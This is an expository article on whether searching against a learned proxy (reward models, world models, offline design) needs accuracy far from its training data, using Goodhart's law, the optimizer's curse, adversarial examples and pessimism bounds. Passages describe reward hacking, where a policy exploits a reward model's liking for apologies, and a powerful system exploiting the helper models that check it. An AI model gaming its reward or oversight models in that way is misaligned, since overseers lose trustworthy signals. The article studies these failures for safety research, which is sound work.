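# Whether safe optimisation against a learned model requires accuracy far from its training data

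## What it means to optimise against a learned model

Optimising against a learned model means training a model to predict how good something is, then searching for whatever the model scores highest. Scientists and engineers do this when real tests are slow or costly. A materials scientist may have the critical temperatures of several thousand superconductors and want the formula of a better one. A software company may have thousands of human ratings of a chatbot's answers and want a chatbot that gets better ratings. The model can score many candidates in the time one real test takes, but the search tends to end at candidates unlike any in the training data, where nobody has checked the model. In drug design, robotics and AI safety, a practical question is whether such a search is safe only if the model is accurate on these unfamiliar candidates. Most AI safety proposals use helper models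 to train or check a more powerful system. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research group FAR AI, argued that these proposals fail if the main system exploits its helpers, and that the helpers will probably be exploitable.

The true value is the quantity that people care about but cannot measure for every candidate. The proxy is the learned model whose score stands in for it. A search is any procedure that moves towards high proxy scores, such as following the model's gradient uphill, drawing a thousand candidates and keeping the one that scores highest, or training a second model by trial and error. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a score a proxy only if it correlates with the true value on the behaviour of some base policy (a policy is a rule, often a neural network, that chooses what to do or say).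 Their definition does not limit how far the score and the true value may diverge in situations the base policy never reaches. Exploitation occurs when a search raises the score through the proxy's errors rather than by raising the true value.

An input is in-distribution if the process that generated the training data would readily have produced it, and out-of-distribution if that process would rarely or never have done so. There is no sharp boundary between the two. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives an example with photographs of altered brightness. At one level of alteration, a classifier's accuracy had dropped by about 13%, but it still labelled more than 80% of the photographs correctly. Whether photographs altered that much count as out-of-distribution is a matter of choice. Researchers also use the term in different ways. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What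 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four meanings and warn that progress on one can be mistaken for progress on all of them.

### Three settings

The simplest setting is designing an object from a fixed set of past measurements. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to fit a neural network to a list of designs and their measured values by minimising the average squared error, then repeatedly adjust a design in whatever direction raises the network's score, without measuring anything new. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) collected test problems of this kind in *Design-Bench*: 21,263 superconductors with their critical temperatures, half of all DNA sequences eight letters long with the strength at which each binds a certain protein, and body shapes for a simulated four-legged robot that should run fast. They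 warn that simply searching for a high learned score yields designs that "fool" the model, much as adversarial examples do (inputs found by searching for a model's mistakes). Staying close to the data does not solve the problem, because the best designs usually lie where the data are sparse, and beating the best known design usually means moving at least a little away from the data. Moving away can be reasonable. For example, if the value is a sum of contributions from independent parts, and the data contain the best version of each part but never all of them together, a model that has learned those contributions can be used to find a design better than any on record.

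Developers of language models optimise against a learned model when they train a policy on a reward model, a proxy fitted to human judgements of answers. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward r so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The comparisons determine only differences in reward, so adding 10 to every score would fit them equally well. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers with high r, usually with a penalty for straying from a reference distribution, typically the outputs of the model before this stage. This training changes a whole distribution of outputs instead of a single design. The trained policy's answers come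 from a different distribution than the answers people judged, so the reward model may have to extrapolate to styles, lengths and formats that were rare in the comparisons, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case where a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy persistently exploited this pattern, and the training run collapsed.

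In planning, the learned model is a world model, which predicts what will follow from an action so that a planner can compare the predicted outcomes. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot arm controlled this way, using a predictor trained on under 62 hours of robot video. Given a photograph of the goal, the planner samples many sequences of movements, uses the model to predict where each leads, shifts its sampling towards those that end nearest the goal, and repeats. The arm makes the first movement of the resulting plan, and then the planner starts again. The developers capped each movement at about 13 centimetres because large movements are relatively out-of-distribution for the model. World models are also used to train policies on imagined experience and to test them, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Safe World Models* that in planning, the planner's search determines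 which parts of the learned dynamics matter most.

*Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much planning can suffer when the search considers actions unlike those in the training data. Standard planners begin with random commands, which make a walking robot twitch rather than walk, whereas the recorded actions used to train the world model are coordinated. Planning over raw commands reached 87% of the goals 20 steps away but only 42% of those 80 steps away. The experiment then kept the same planner and data but changed the space of actions so that the planner's first candidates resembled recorded ones. Success at 80 steps rose to 62%, so a good part of the difficulty, though not all of it, came from which actions the planner considered.

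### A straight line fitted to a curve

In a one-variable example, let the true value of a design x be f(x) = 4x − x². This curve rises from 0 at x = 0 to a peak of 4 at x = 2, then falls to 0 at x = 4 and −60 at x = 10. The designer does not know the curve, but has many measurements spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1 and fits the best straight line to them, 3x + 1/6.

The line's error (prediction minus truth) is x² − x + 1/6. On the data, the error never exceeds 0.17 in either direction and the correlation between line and curve is 0.996, so the line easily meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy. Over the whole range from 0 to 10, the correlation is −0.92.

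The line keeps rising, so a search for its highest score always returns the largest x in its range, and the outcome depends on where that range ends. The last column of the table gives the regret, which is the true value of the best available choice (here x = 2, worth 4) minus the true value of the choice the search returns.

| Search runs from 0 up to | Design chosen | Predicted value | True value | Regret |
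|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.2 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 12.2 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 30.2 | −60 | 64 |

With a limit of 2, the prediction is too high by 2.2, thirteen times the worst error on the data, but the chosen design is still the best one. Choosing well only requires the proxy to rank candidates correctly. Between 0 and 2, the line and the curve both rise, so the line ranks every pair of designs correctly no matter how wrong its predictions are. In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use this point as the basis for a theory of design from fixed data. The error they try to bound is the chance that a model ranks a near-optimal design below a clearly worse one.

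*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the same idea to define a safe world model as one that never ranks one policy above another when their true order is the reverse. The line breaks that rule as soon as the search may go past x = 2. For example, it ranks x = 4 above x = 1, though their true values are 0 and 3. The standard is very hard to meet, because the paper proves that, leaving trivial cases aside, a world model avoids every such reversal on a large set of policies only if it ranks all of them exactly by their true values.

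The designer cannot tell from the measurements between 0 and 1 alone that 2 is the place to stop. Knowing that the truth was quadratic, the designer could have fitted a quadratic and made correct predictions all the way to 10. A designer who kept the line and guessed a limit of 4 would have chosen a design worth 0, even though the data already included one worth 3.

### What "robust" can mean

People who say that a model must be robust out of distribution may mean any of four conditions. The most demanding is that the model be accurate everywhere. For the line, that would mean a small error at every x from 0 to 10, but at x = 10 it is wrong by 90. One could check this condition for eight-letter DNA sequences, because a complete table of them is feasible, but not for essays or robot movements.

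A weaker requirement is that the model be accurate wherever the search goes. A search with a limit of 2 doesn't use the prediction at x = 9. In *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that accuracy along the search's own path is enough for several standard procedures, including a form of gradient descent on convex (bowl-shaped) functions. They contrast this with good average accuracy on the data, which is not enough. Earlier theorists had constructed families of functions that are easy to learn on average and easy to minimise if they can be queried, but whose minimum no method can get near from any reasonable number of samples. Some searches don't need even accuracy along the path. The line is off by 2.2 at x = 2, but the search that ends there loses nothing.

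A score that is too low may make the search miss a good design, while a score that is too high may make it choose a bad one. This suggests requiring only that the proxy never be too high where the search goes. If the score never exceeds the true value there, whatever the search chooses is worth at least its score. Suppose the designer scores each design at 3x up to x = 1, which is never above the curve, and gives everything beyond 1 a flat −60, the lowest true value in the range. This proxy is wrong by 64 at x = 2, yet a search all the way to 10 returns x = 1, which is worth 3, only 1 less than the best design. Choosing by deliberately low estimates like this is called pessimism.

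Something close to this can happen with a real reward model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on questions with an answer key. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true rate of correct answers for all 100 training steps, even as the policy's answers changed. But a reward that is slightly too low on average can still be much too high for a few answers.

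The remaining condition allows the model to be wrong outside its data, provided it can flag where its predictions are unreliable. For example, the line could come with a warning for every x above 1. The search might then discard those designs and settle for x = 1, or the designer might measure a few of them and find that the true value at x = 2 is 4. The warning does not make the predictions more accurate, so its value depends on how it is used. It also needs a threshold, but the error grows gradually, from 0.28 at x = 1.1 to 0.92 at x = 1.5, so there is no natural place to set one. Reliable warnings are also hard to produce. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the popular detectors, which rely on a supervised model's uncertainty or internal features, do not test whether an input comes from outside the training distribution,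 and that there is no simple fix.

### What "safe" can mean

A laboratory that runs hundreds of searches and tests every result before using it mostly wants low average regret, meaning that little true value is lost on average. Where the output is used without testing, as with a command to a vehicle, people may care much more about avoiding any single disastrous output. These two aims can rank methods in opposite orders. Suppose a faulty method searches the line up to x = 2 in 99 runs out of 100 and up to x = 10 in the remaining run. It finds the best design, worth 4, in the 99 runs and returns a design worth −60 in the other, so its average regret is 64/100, or 0.64. A cautious method that always returns x = 1 has a regret of 1 every time. The faulty method is better on average, but its worst output is far worse than anything the cautious method returns.

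A model's average error can also mislead. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small grid world in which a simulated agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They gave the same planner two world models whose total prediction errors differed by 1%. The agent succeeded 97% of the time with one model, whose errors fell on irrelevant details, but only 37% of the time with the other, because its errors fell mostly on things like the positions of the agent and the key. Wang and colleagues also found that trained models can be systematically wrong about rare events that decide the outcome, which barely affect the average error. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* raised the same concern about AI in general, that worst-case robustness may keep lagging behind average-case ability.

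Whether a safe search requires a robust model depends on which condition "robust" refers to and which harm "safe" rules out. If robust means accurate everywhere and safe means low regret, the search up to 2 is a counterexample. If the aim is to rule out a disaster, a proxy that never overestimates true value is enough whenever its best score is acceptable, though the designer misses some value as a result. The search up to 2 met none of the four conditions and still found the best design, but only by luck, since nobody could have used the data to distinguish a limit of 2 from a limit of 4. Anyone approving a real search needs grounds for trusting the result before they know its true value.

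## Why a search finds the model's errors

In the straight-line example, the search always returned a design that scored above its true value, and the gap grew as the search went further. Searches produce such gaps through selection and extrapolation. Selection produces them because, when scores contain random errors, the highest scorer probably has a large error in its favour, even if every candidate resembles the training data. Extrapolation produces them when the search leaves the region where the data constrained the model and reaches errors that could not be detected from the data. A designer can often estimate the effect of selection from familiar data, but may learn nothing from those data about the effect of extrapolation.

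### Selection among familiar candidates

Suppose a laboratory scores 100 equally good designs, and each score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is unbiased, but the laboratory picks the highest, which overestimates the design's true value by 2.5 on average. For n designs the average overestimate is n∫xφ(x)Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹dx, where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal, as *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) explains. That comes to 1.5 for 10 designs and 3.2 for 1,000. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Auction theorists already knew of a similar effect, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

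The candidates usually differ in true value. The last two columns of the table show the case where true values vary as much as the errors do, with both score and value given relative to the average candidate.

| Candidates | Overestimate if all are equally good | Winner's score if they differ | Winner's true value if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
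| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

A wider search widens the gap between the top-scoring candidate's score and its true value, but it also raises that true value. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he says the person choosing expects too much from their decisions, though the decisions themselves are not bad. Expecting too much can still do harm. In the middle row of the table, a laboratory that builds its top-scoring design only if it expects a value of at least 3 would go ahead and get 1.8.

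The curse also weakens as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler calculated this for three options with errors of standard deviation 1, and corrected the figures in Smith and Winkler (2007). When the three are equally good, the average disappointment is 0.85. When their true values are 1 apart, the best option scores highest 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper printed 0.22). When they are 3 apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07.

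Their remedy is to combine each score with a prior, which is the distribution of true values expected before seeing any scores. If true values have mean m and variance τ², and errors have variance σ², the corrected estimate for a score V is m + (V − m) · τ²/(τ² + σ²). In the table, m is 0 and τ equals σ, so the correction halves every score and turns 3.5 into the correct 1.8.

Pulling scores towards the average doesn't change their ranking when all errors are equally large, but it can change which candidate is chosen when some scores are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay about Smith and Winkler's paper, gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled exactly. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them reads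 60. Choosing the box with the highest label therefore loses five coins. A correction that pulled the noisy labels strongly towards the average, and left the exact one alone, would have ranked the 50-coin box first. A learned model's errors are often similarly uneven, small where data are plentiful and large where they are sparse, so a search for the highest score tends to favour candidates the data cover poorly.

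The accuracy of the correction depends on the prior. If the designer in the middle row of the table believed that true values had a standard deviation of 2 rather than 1, the formula would keep four fifths of the score and give an estimate of 2.8, still 1.1 too high. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so after selection. They work on randomised product tests at Meta, and their method adjusts the correction to each test. In a fuller version of the paper, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that the method beat existing ones even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. But the noise in a randomised test is fairly easy to estimate, much easier than the size of a neural network's error on a particular design.

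The distribution of the errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a score that equals the true value plus an error. Selecting for high scores does little damage if the errors are normally distributed. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, huge errors are more common than huge true values, and among the top scorers a higher score goes with a lower true value.

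A simpler case shows how more searching can then make the result worse. True values are standard normal, and the score is exactly right except for one candidate in 10,000, which scores 10 too high. A search through 1,000 candidates usually includes none of these errors and returns a candidate with a true value of about 3.2. A search through 100,000 includes about ten overscored candidates, which outscore all the others, so it returns the best of the ten, with a true value of about 1.5. The average error over all candidates is only 0.001, and the overscored ones may all resemble the training data. If they do, accuracy far from that data is not enough to make the search safe.

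### Errors that a second model shares

If the only problem is random error, a simple check is to choose an option with one model and score it with another trained on separate data. The second model's error on that option did not affect the choice, so it is as likely to be negative as positive. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this check fails when both models are wrong in the same way.

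In one of their examples, a single number t between 0 and 1 describes a treatment. Suppose the true benefit rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to a peak of 1 at t = 0.99, then drops back to 0 at t = 1. The data cover the whole range evenly and contain no noise. The best straight line through the origin has a slope of 0.995 and a typical error of about 0.06, so it looks accurate. Its highest prediction is 0.995, at t = 1, where the true benefit is 0. A second line fitted to fresh data would be identical, because the error comes from the shape of the model rather than a shortage of data. Only 1% of the data lie in the region where the line fails badly, so a test of average accuracy barely detects the problem.

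Choosing a model flexible enough to represent the truth does not necessarily help. In another example from Bastani and colleagues, refugees can go to city A or city B, and their outcomes depend only on a personal characteristic x, improving by b for each unit of x in either city. Past officials sent nearly everyone to B, so the data cannot show whether x matters in both cities or only in B. Regularisation, the standard practice of pulling a model's coefficients towards zero to avoid fitting noise, splits the effect evenly between a term for x in both cities and an extra term for x in B. The model's predictions are then right for B, but for A it predicts only half the disadvantage of a low x. A search for the best assignment therefore sends everyone with below-average x to A, with a predicted average gain of about 0.2b per refugee, although the true gain is zero. With enough data, models fitted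 to separate samples predict nearly the same false gain.

The problem is common in practice. Of 55 recent papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from decisions based on data, Bastani and colleagues found that 53 had estimated those gains with a model, 35 of them with the same model used to make the decisions. They also built a realistic simulation of refugee placement in which no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still reported employment gains of around 60%, within the 22% to 75% range published for real placement data. This does not prove that the published gains are false. One of the teams that published them has since begun measuring gains without such a model, and Bastani and colleagues call its preliminary results promising.

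### Extrapolation and Goodhart's law

Selection and extrapolation both come under Goodhart's law, which comes from a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart and is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

*Regressional* Goodhart is the selection effect. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for high noise. This happens with any inexact measure.

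*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the search moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the model was too simple. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a low-degree polynomial that fits well because the higher-order terms are small in the observed range. The line fitted to 4x − x² failed in this way, since it has no squared term and more measurements between 0 and 1 would not have added one. In other cases the model was right about the observed region, but the world works differently outside it. For example, wind speed varies with height in one way below the atmospheric boundary layer and in another way above it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply. Bayes' rule still applies,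 but the prior must then describe how the truth might behave outside the observed region.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen with a reward model. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, the reward model may learn to reward length, and a search will then produce longer answers that are no better. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals that exploits the choice of proxy. The 2022 experiments used models too weak for such strategies, and the paper warned that its results might not carry over to more capable ones.

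### Errors close to the data

A search can find large errors without going far, and the best-studied evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They succeeded with every image they tried. For AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, the average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. People could hardly see the difference, but AlexNet labelled all the altered images printed in the paper as ostriches. Szegedy and colleagues called such inputs adversarial examples, though an ordinary optimisation procedure can find them without an agent that has goals of its own.

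Random changes to an input cause far fewer errors than adversarial ones. One network that read handwritten digits misread every digit after adversarial changes of average size 0.065. It misread only 4.3% of digits when the changes were random noise of size 0.3, more than four times as large.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained the difference with arithmetic in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. Raising each input by 0.01 where its weight is positive, and lowering it by 0.01 where its weight is negative, adds 0.001 to the output per input, or 10 in total. If the directions are random instead, most of the contributions cancel and the output typically moves by about 0.1, even though the altered input is just as far from the original. In general, if n inputs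 each move by ε in the direction of their weight's sign, the output shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. Moving them in random directions typically shifts it only in proportion to the square root of n.

The same arithmetic shows why ordinary sampling rarely finds these inputs. The best of 1,000 random changes would move the output by about 0.3. To move it by 10, a random change must get all 10,000 directions right, which has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance. The gradient (the direction in which the output rises fastest) gives all of them in one calculation. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to attack a network that read handwritten digits, moving each pixel by 0.25 in the direction that most increased the error. The network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training similar networks on digits with random noise of the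 same size barely helped, and they still misread between 86% and 90% of digits altered using the gradient.

Researchers disagreed about what these errors look like. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that they lie in tiny pockets scattered everywhere, like the rational numbers among the reals. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objected that this doesn't explain why a network would learn such a strange rule. Goodfellow and colleagues found broad, continuous ranges of wrong answers along the gradient direction, which is also evidence against tiny pockets.

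The linear explanation of adversarial examples assumes that a network behaves almost linearly around an image, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption. The common kind of network consists of many linear pieces joined together. The original and altered images lay on different pieces, and the network's slope changed more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. This rules out the strict version of the linear explanation, but many small contributions can still add up if the slopes of successive pieces point in roughly the same direction.

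Far from real images, errors are common enough that no search is necessary. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise, it assigned 98% of them to some digit with a probability above one half. A search helps to get a *particular* wrong answer. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images that looked like nothing recognisable, and networks assigned many of them to familiar classes with near-certainty. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the images that the network scored higher for each class were kept to produce the next generation. Goodfellow and colleagues used a quicker method, changing the noise with a single gradient step. Their classifier for small colour photographs never labelled the original noise as an aeroplane, but it did so about a quarter of the time after the step.

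### Bugs or useful patterns

Errors like these might be accidents of one network's training, or they might come from patterns that any network would learn from the same data. The difference matters if a designer hopes to catch a proxy's mistakes with a second model. Szegedy and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of a dataset. The second misclassified only 5.9% of the adversarial examples built against the first, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of similar size. When the researchers enlarged the changes to 0.1, it misclassified 43% of the adversarial examples, but only 2.7% of images with noise of that size. So the second model would have caught most of the mistakes that the smaller changes caused, but far fewer of those from the larger ones.

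Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the patterns adversarial examples exploit really do predict the label. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an adversary has made the worst small change allowed to the input. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will also rely on predictive textures too faint for people to see.

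To test this, they took photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and picked a wrong class for each. They altered each image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, then recorded the wrong class as its label. To a person, every image in the new training set looked mislabelled. In one version, the wrong class depended on the original one, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible animal would call real dogs cats and fail on normal photographs. But new networks trained on these images reached good accuracy on unaltered test photographs with correct labels. The invisible changes must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

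Replies to the paper narrowed the conclusion. Gabriel Goh pointed out that the definition also admits features that combine a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues answered that networks trained on such combinations would not have worked on normal photographs. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use predictive features, so a network trained on them learns nothing general. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can exist both with and without predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the second kind "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one set of weights. A second model has a fair chance of catching such a bug, but it offers much less protection against a fragile pattern that does predict the true value in the data, because it will probably have learned the same pattern.

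### Where the comparison with proxies breaks down

Adversarial examples show that a model can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still make large errors nearby, but they exaggerate the danger in some respects. The attacker allows only changes too small to alter what the image shows, so any change of label is an error. A search for a better design isn't restricted in this way and can raise the score by raising the true value, as happened with the straight line between x = 1 and x = 2. The search mainly exploits errors when they raise the score further or more easily than real improvements do. Small changes to a design can also change its true value. If altering one letter of a DNA sequence sharply changes the predicted binding strength, only a measurement can show whether the model is wrong.

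The errors a search finds also depend on its method. Drawing 1,000 answers from a language model and keeping the highest scorer resembles trying random changes more than following a gradient, so it is unlikely to find an input that needs thousands of coordinated adjustments. But it can still find errors that are reasonably common among ordinary answers. Methods that start each round from the best results of the previous one can reach much rarer inputs without using the model's gradient, as Nguyen and colleagues did by evolving images. Reinforcement learning also accumulates small gains over many rounds. Text and game moves cannot change by tiny amounts, but this offers little protection, since searches have found ways to beat Go programs that play better than any human.

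Adversarial examples show that a search can be unsafe even when it stays close to the data. In the arithmetic example, two changes of the same size moved the output by 0.1 and by 10, so any limit on distance that allows one also allows the other. A limit on how improbable an input may be could in principle exclude only the coordinated change, because the process behind the data would almost never produce it. A limit on distance can also exclude inputs where the model is accurate, as it would have done for the straight line at x = 2.

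## Working out which inputs the model must be right about

A proxy's errors do harm only by changing what the search chooses. Let f(x) be the true value of a candidate x, and g(x) its proxy score. Let a be the best candidate in the search's range and b the one with the highest score. The regret then splits into three parts:

f(a) − f(b) = [f(a) − g(a)] + [g(a) − g(b)] + [g(b) − f(b)]

The middle part is never positive, because b has the highest score. So the regret is at most the amount by which the proxy underrates the best candidate plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. Errors on other candidates have no direct effect. When the straight-line search ran up to x = 4, the line overrated the chosen design by 12.2 and the best design by 2.2, so the regret could be at most 12.2 − 2.2 = 10, and it was 4.

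*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) derives a similar split for policies that act over many steps. The overrating term, which the paper calls spurious correlation, includes the selection effect described earlier. The underrating term is easier to control because the best policy does not depend on the data, so in simple cases the errors in unbiased estimates of its value average to zero.

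### Accuracy on everything searched

If the proxy is within ε of the truth on every candidate searched, it scores the best candidate at most ε too low and the chosen candidate at most ε too high. The regret is then at most 2ε if the search chooses the candidate with the highest score. Stopping at a score δ below the highest adds at most δ to the regret.

The regret can come close to this limit. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two designs are worth 0.80 and 0.61. If the proxy scores them 0.70 and 0.71, the search picks the second and loses 0.19. Because ε is the largest error in the search's range, a small average error does not guarantee a small regret. If the candidates are policies, only the predicted average value of each policy has to be within ε of its true average value, so errors on individual outputs may cancel.

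Accuracy everywhere in the search's range is therefore enough for low regret, but not necessary. A proxy that scores every candidate 100 too high has an ε of 100 but a regret of zero.

### Scores that are never too high

If a proxy never scores any candidate above its true value, the proxy's regret is at most the amount by which it underrates the best candidate, however badly it underrates the others.

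*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) illustrates this with a three-armed bandit, a problem in which each of three options, or "arms", gives a random reward. The designer must choose one arm using only records of past trials. The table adds invented numbers to the paper's example. The noise in each trial has a standard deviation of 1, and the error bar after n trials is two standard errors, or 2/√n.

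| Arm | Trials | True mean | Estimate | Error bar | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.70 | ±0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.90 | ±1.00 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 400 | 0.60 | 0.65 | ±0.10 | 0.55 |

Choosing the arm with the highest estimate selects arm 2 and loses 0.7. Choosing the arm with the highest low estimate selects arm 3 and loses 0.2. The second rule limits regret because the chosen arm is worth at least its own low estimate, which is at least as high as the best arm's low estimate. The regret is therefore at most the best arm's true mean minus its low estimate, here 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. The estimate for arm 2 is wrong by 0.8, but that doesn't affect the bound.

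With error bars like these, an arm's true mean exceeds its low estimate by at most twice the error bar. Similarly, for problems with many steps, Jin and colleagues prove that the regret is at most twice the expected total of the error bars along the best policy's path.

The same argument works for a comparison with any arm, not only the best. Suppose the true mean of arm 2 were 1.8, which its error bar allows. The pessimistic search would still choose arm 3 and do 1.2 worse than arm 2, but it would be at most 0.3 worse than arm 1. From the data, the designer knows only that arm 3 is worth at least 0.55, and cannot rule out that arm 2 is much better.

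This also explains why the flat score of −60 worked in the straight-line example. That proxy underrated the best design, x = 2, by 64, so comparing with x = 2 gives a useless bound. But it gave x = 1 its exact true score of 3, so the search could not do worse than x = 1.

Pessimism is not the best rule by every standard. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) considers the worst case over all bandit problems with given numbers of trials for each arm. No rule can guarantee a worst-case regret much below 1/√n, where n is the number of trials of the least-tried arm, and suitably adjusted optimistic rules do as well as pessimistic ones by this standard. Pessimism has the advantage when the data cover a good option well.

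A designer who trusts a prior and cares about average regret also has no reason to be pessimistic. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, in this case, correcting the estimates for the prior and choosing the highest, as in Smith and Winkler's remedy, gives the lowest average regret of any rule. With a prior of mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3, the three estimates in the table become 0.68, 0.61 and 0.65, so this rule picks arm 1, which is the best. Pessimism is more useful when nobody has a prior they trust, or when a bad choice would be very harmful.

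### Coverage

When the candidates are chatbots or robot controllers, nobody can count past trials of each one, so theorists measure coverage, or how well the data represent what a policy would do. Jiang and Xie give each policy a coefficient C, the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in a situation and how often the data contain that combination. A high C means poor coverage. If a chatbot answers with a table 20% of the time, and only 1% of the answers in the data are tables, C is at least 20.

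The coefficient C limits how much larger a model's error can be on the policy's own behaviour than on the data. The average squared error is the sum of each input's squared error times its frequency. The policy raises no input's frequency by more than a factor of C, so it raises the average squared error by at most C and the typical error, which is the square root of that average, by at most √C. If a model's typical error is 0.01 on the data, it is at most 0.045 on the behaviour of a policy with C = 20.

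In planning, the data need to cover single steps rather than whole plans. Jiang and Xie give an example with two actions and a situation that never changes. If the actions in the data are chosen at random, a particular sequence of 20 actions appears only about once in a million records, but each action makes up half the data.

The coefficient can also overstate how much data a designer needs. If the value is a linear function of known features, the data need to vary only in the directions that the policy uses. The model can then be accurate on inputs that never appear in the data, as in the earlier example of a design whose parts contribute independently. This accuracy depends on the value actually being linear, which data from a narrow region may not be enough to test.

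Jiang and Xie prove one guarantee for choosing the policy with the highest estimated value and another for choosing the policy with the highest pessimistic estimate. Both require the class of models to be able to represent certain value functions, which predict the total future reward of taking an action in a situation and then following a given policy. Both also require the class to be Bellman complete for certain policies, meaning that for any function in the class, the immediate reward plus the function's value one step later is also a function in the class. Without Bellman completeness, learning can diverge even with infinite data and a class that contains the correct value function.

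| | Plain maximisation | Pessimistic maximisation |
|---|---|---|
| Data must cover | Every policy considered | The policy one hopes to match |
| Class must contain the value functions of | Every policy considered | Every policy considered |
| Bellman completeness must hold for | Every policy considered | The policy one hopes to match |
| Regret bound grows with | √(largest C of any policy considered ÷ number of samples) | √(C of the policy to match ÷ number of samples) |

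The theorem's low estimate for a policy is the lowest value that any function consistent with the data gives it. Suppose a search considers one policy with C = 10,000, but the designer only hopes to match another with C = 4. Switching from plain to pessimistic maximisation then reduces the bound by a factor of about 50. Both guarantees treat the data as independent samples of single steps.

Covering every policy may be impossible. If each of 20 steps offers two actions and every sequence of actions leads to a different endpoint, there are about a million endpoints. In any dataset, at least one endpoint gets at most a millionth of the records, so a policy that always reaches it has a C of at least a million. Che (2025) makes a similar point in *A Tutorial* about Go, where almost any position can be reached by some policy.

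Coverage alone is not enough either. Che collects results on which combinations of assumptions make learning possible with a reasonable amount of data. In one result, the data cover every policy and the function class contains every policy's value function, yet some problems still need an impractical amount of data when the records are of isolated steps, though they become feasible with records of complete runs.

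### No method escapes poor coverage

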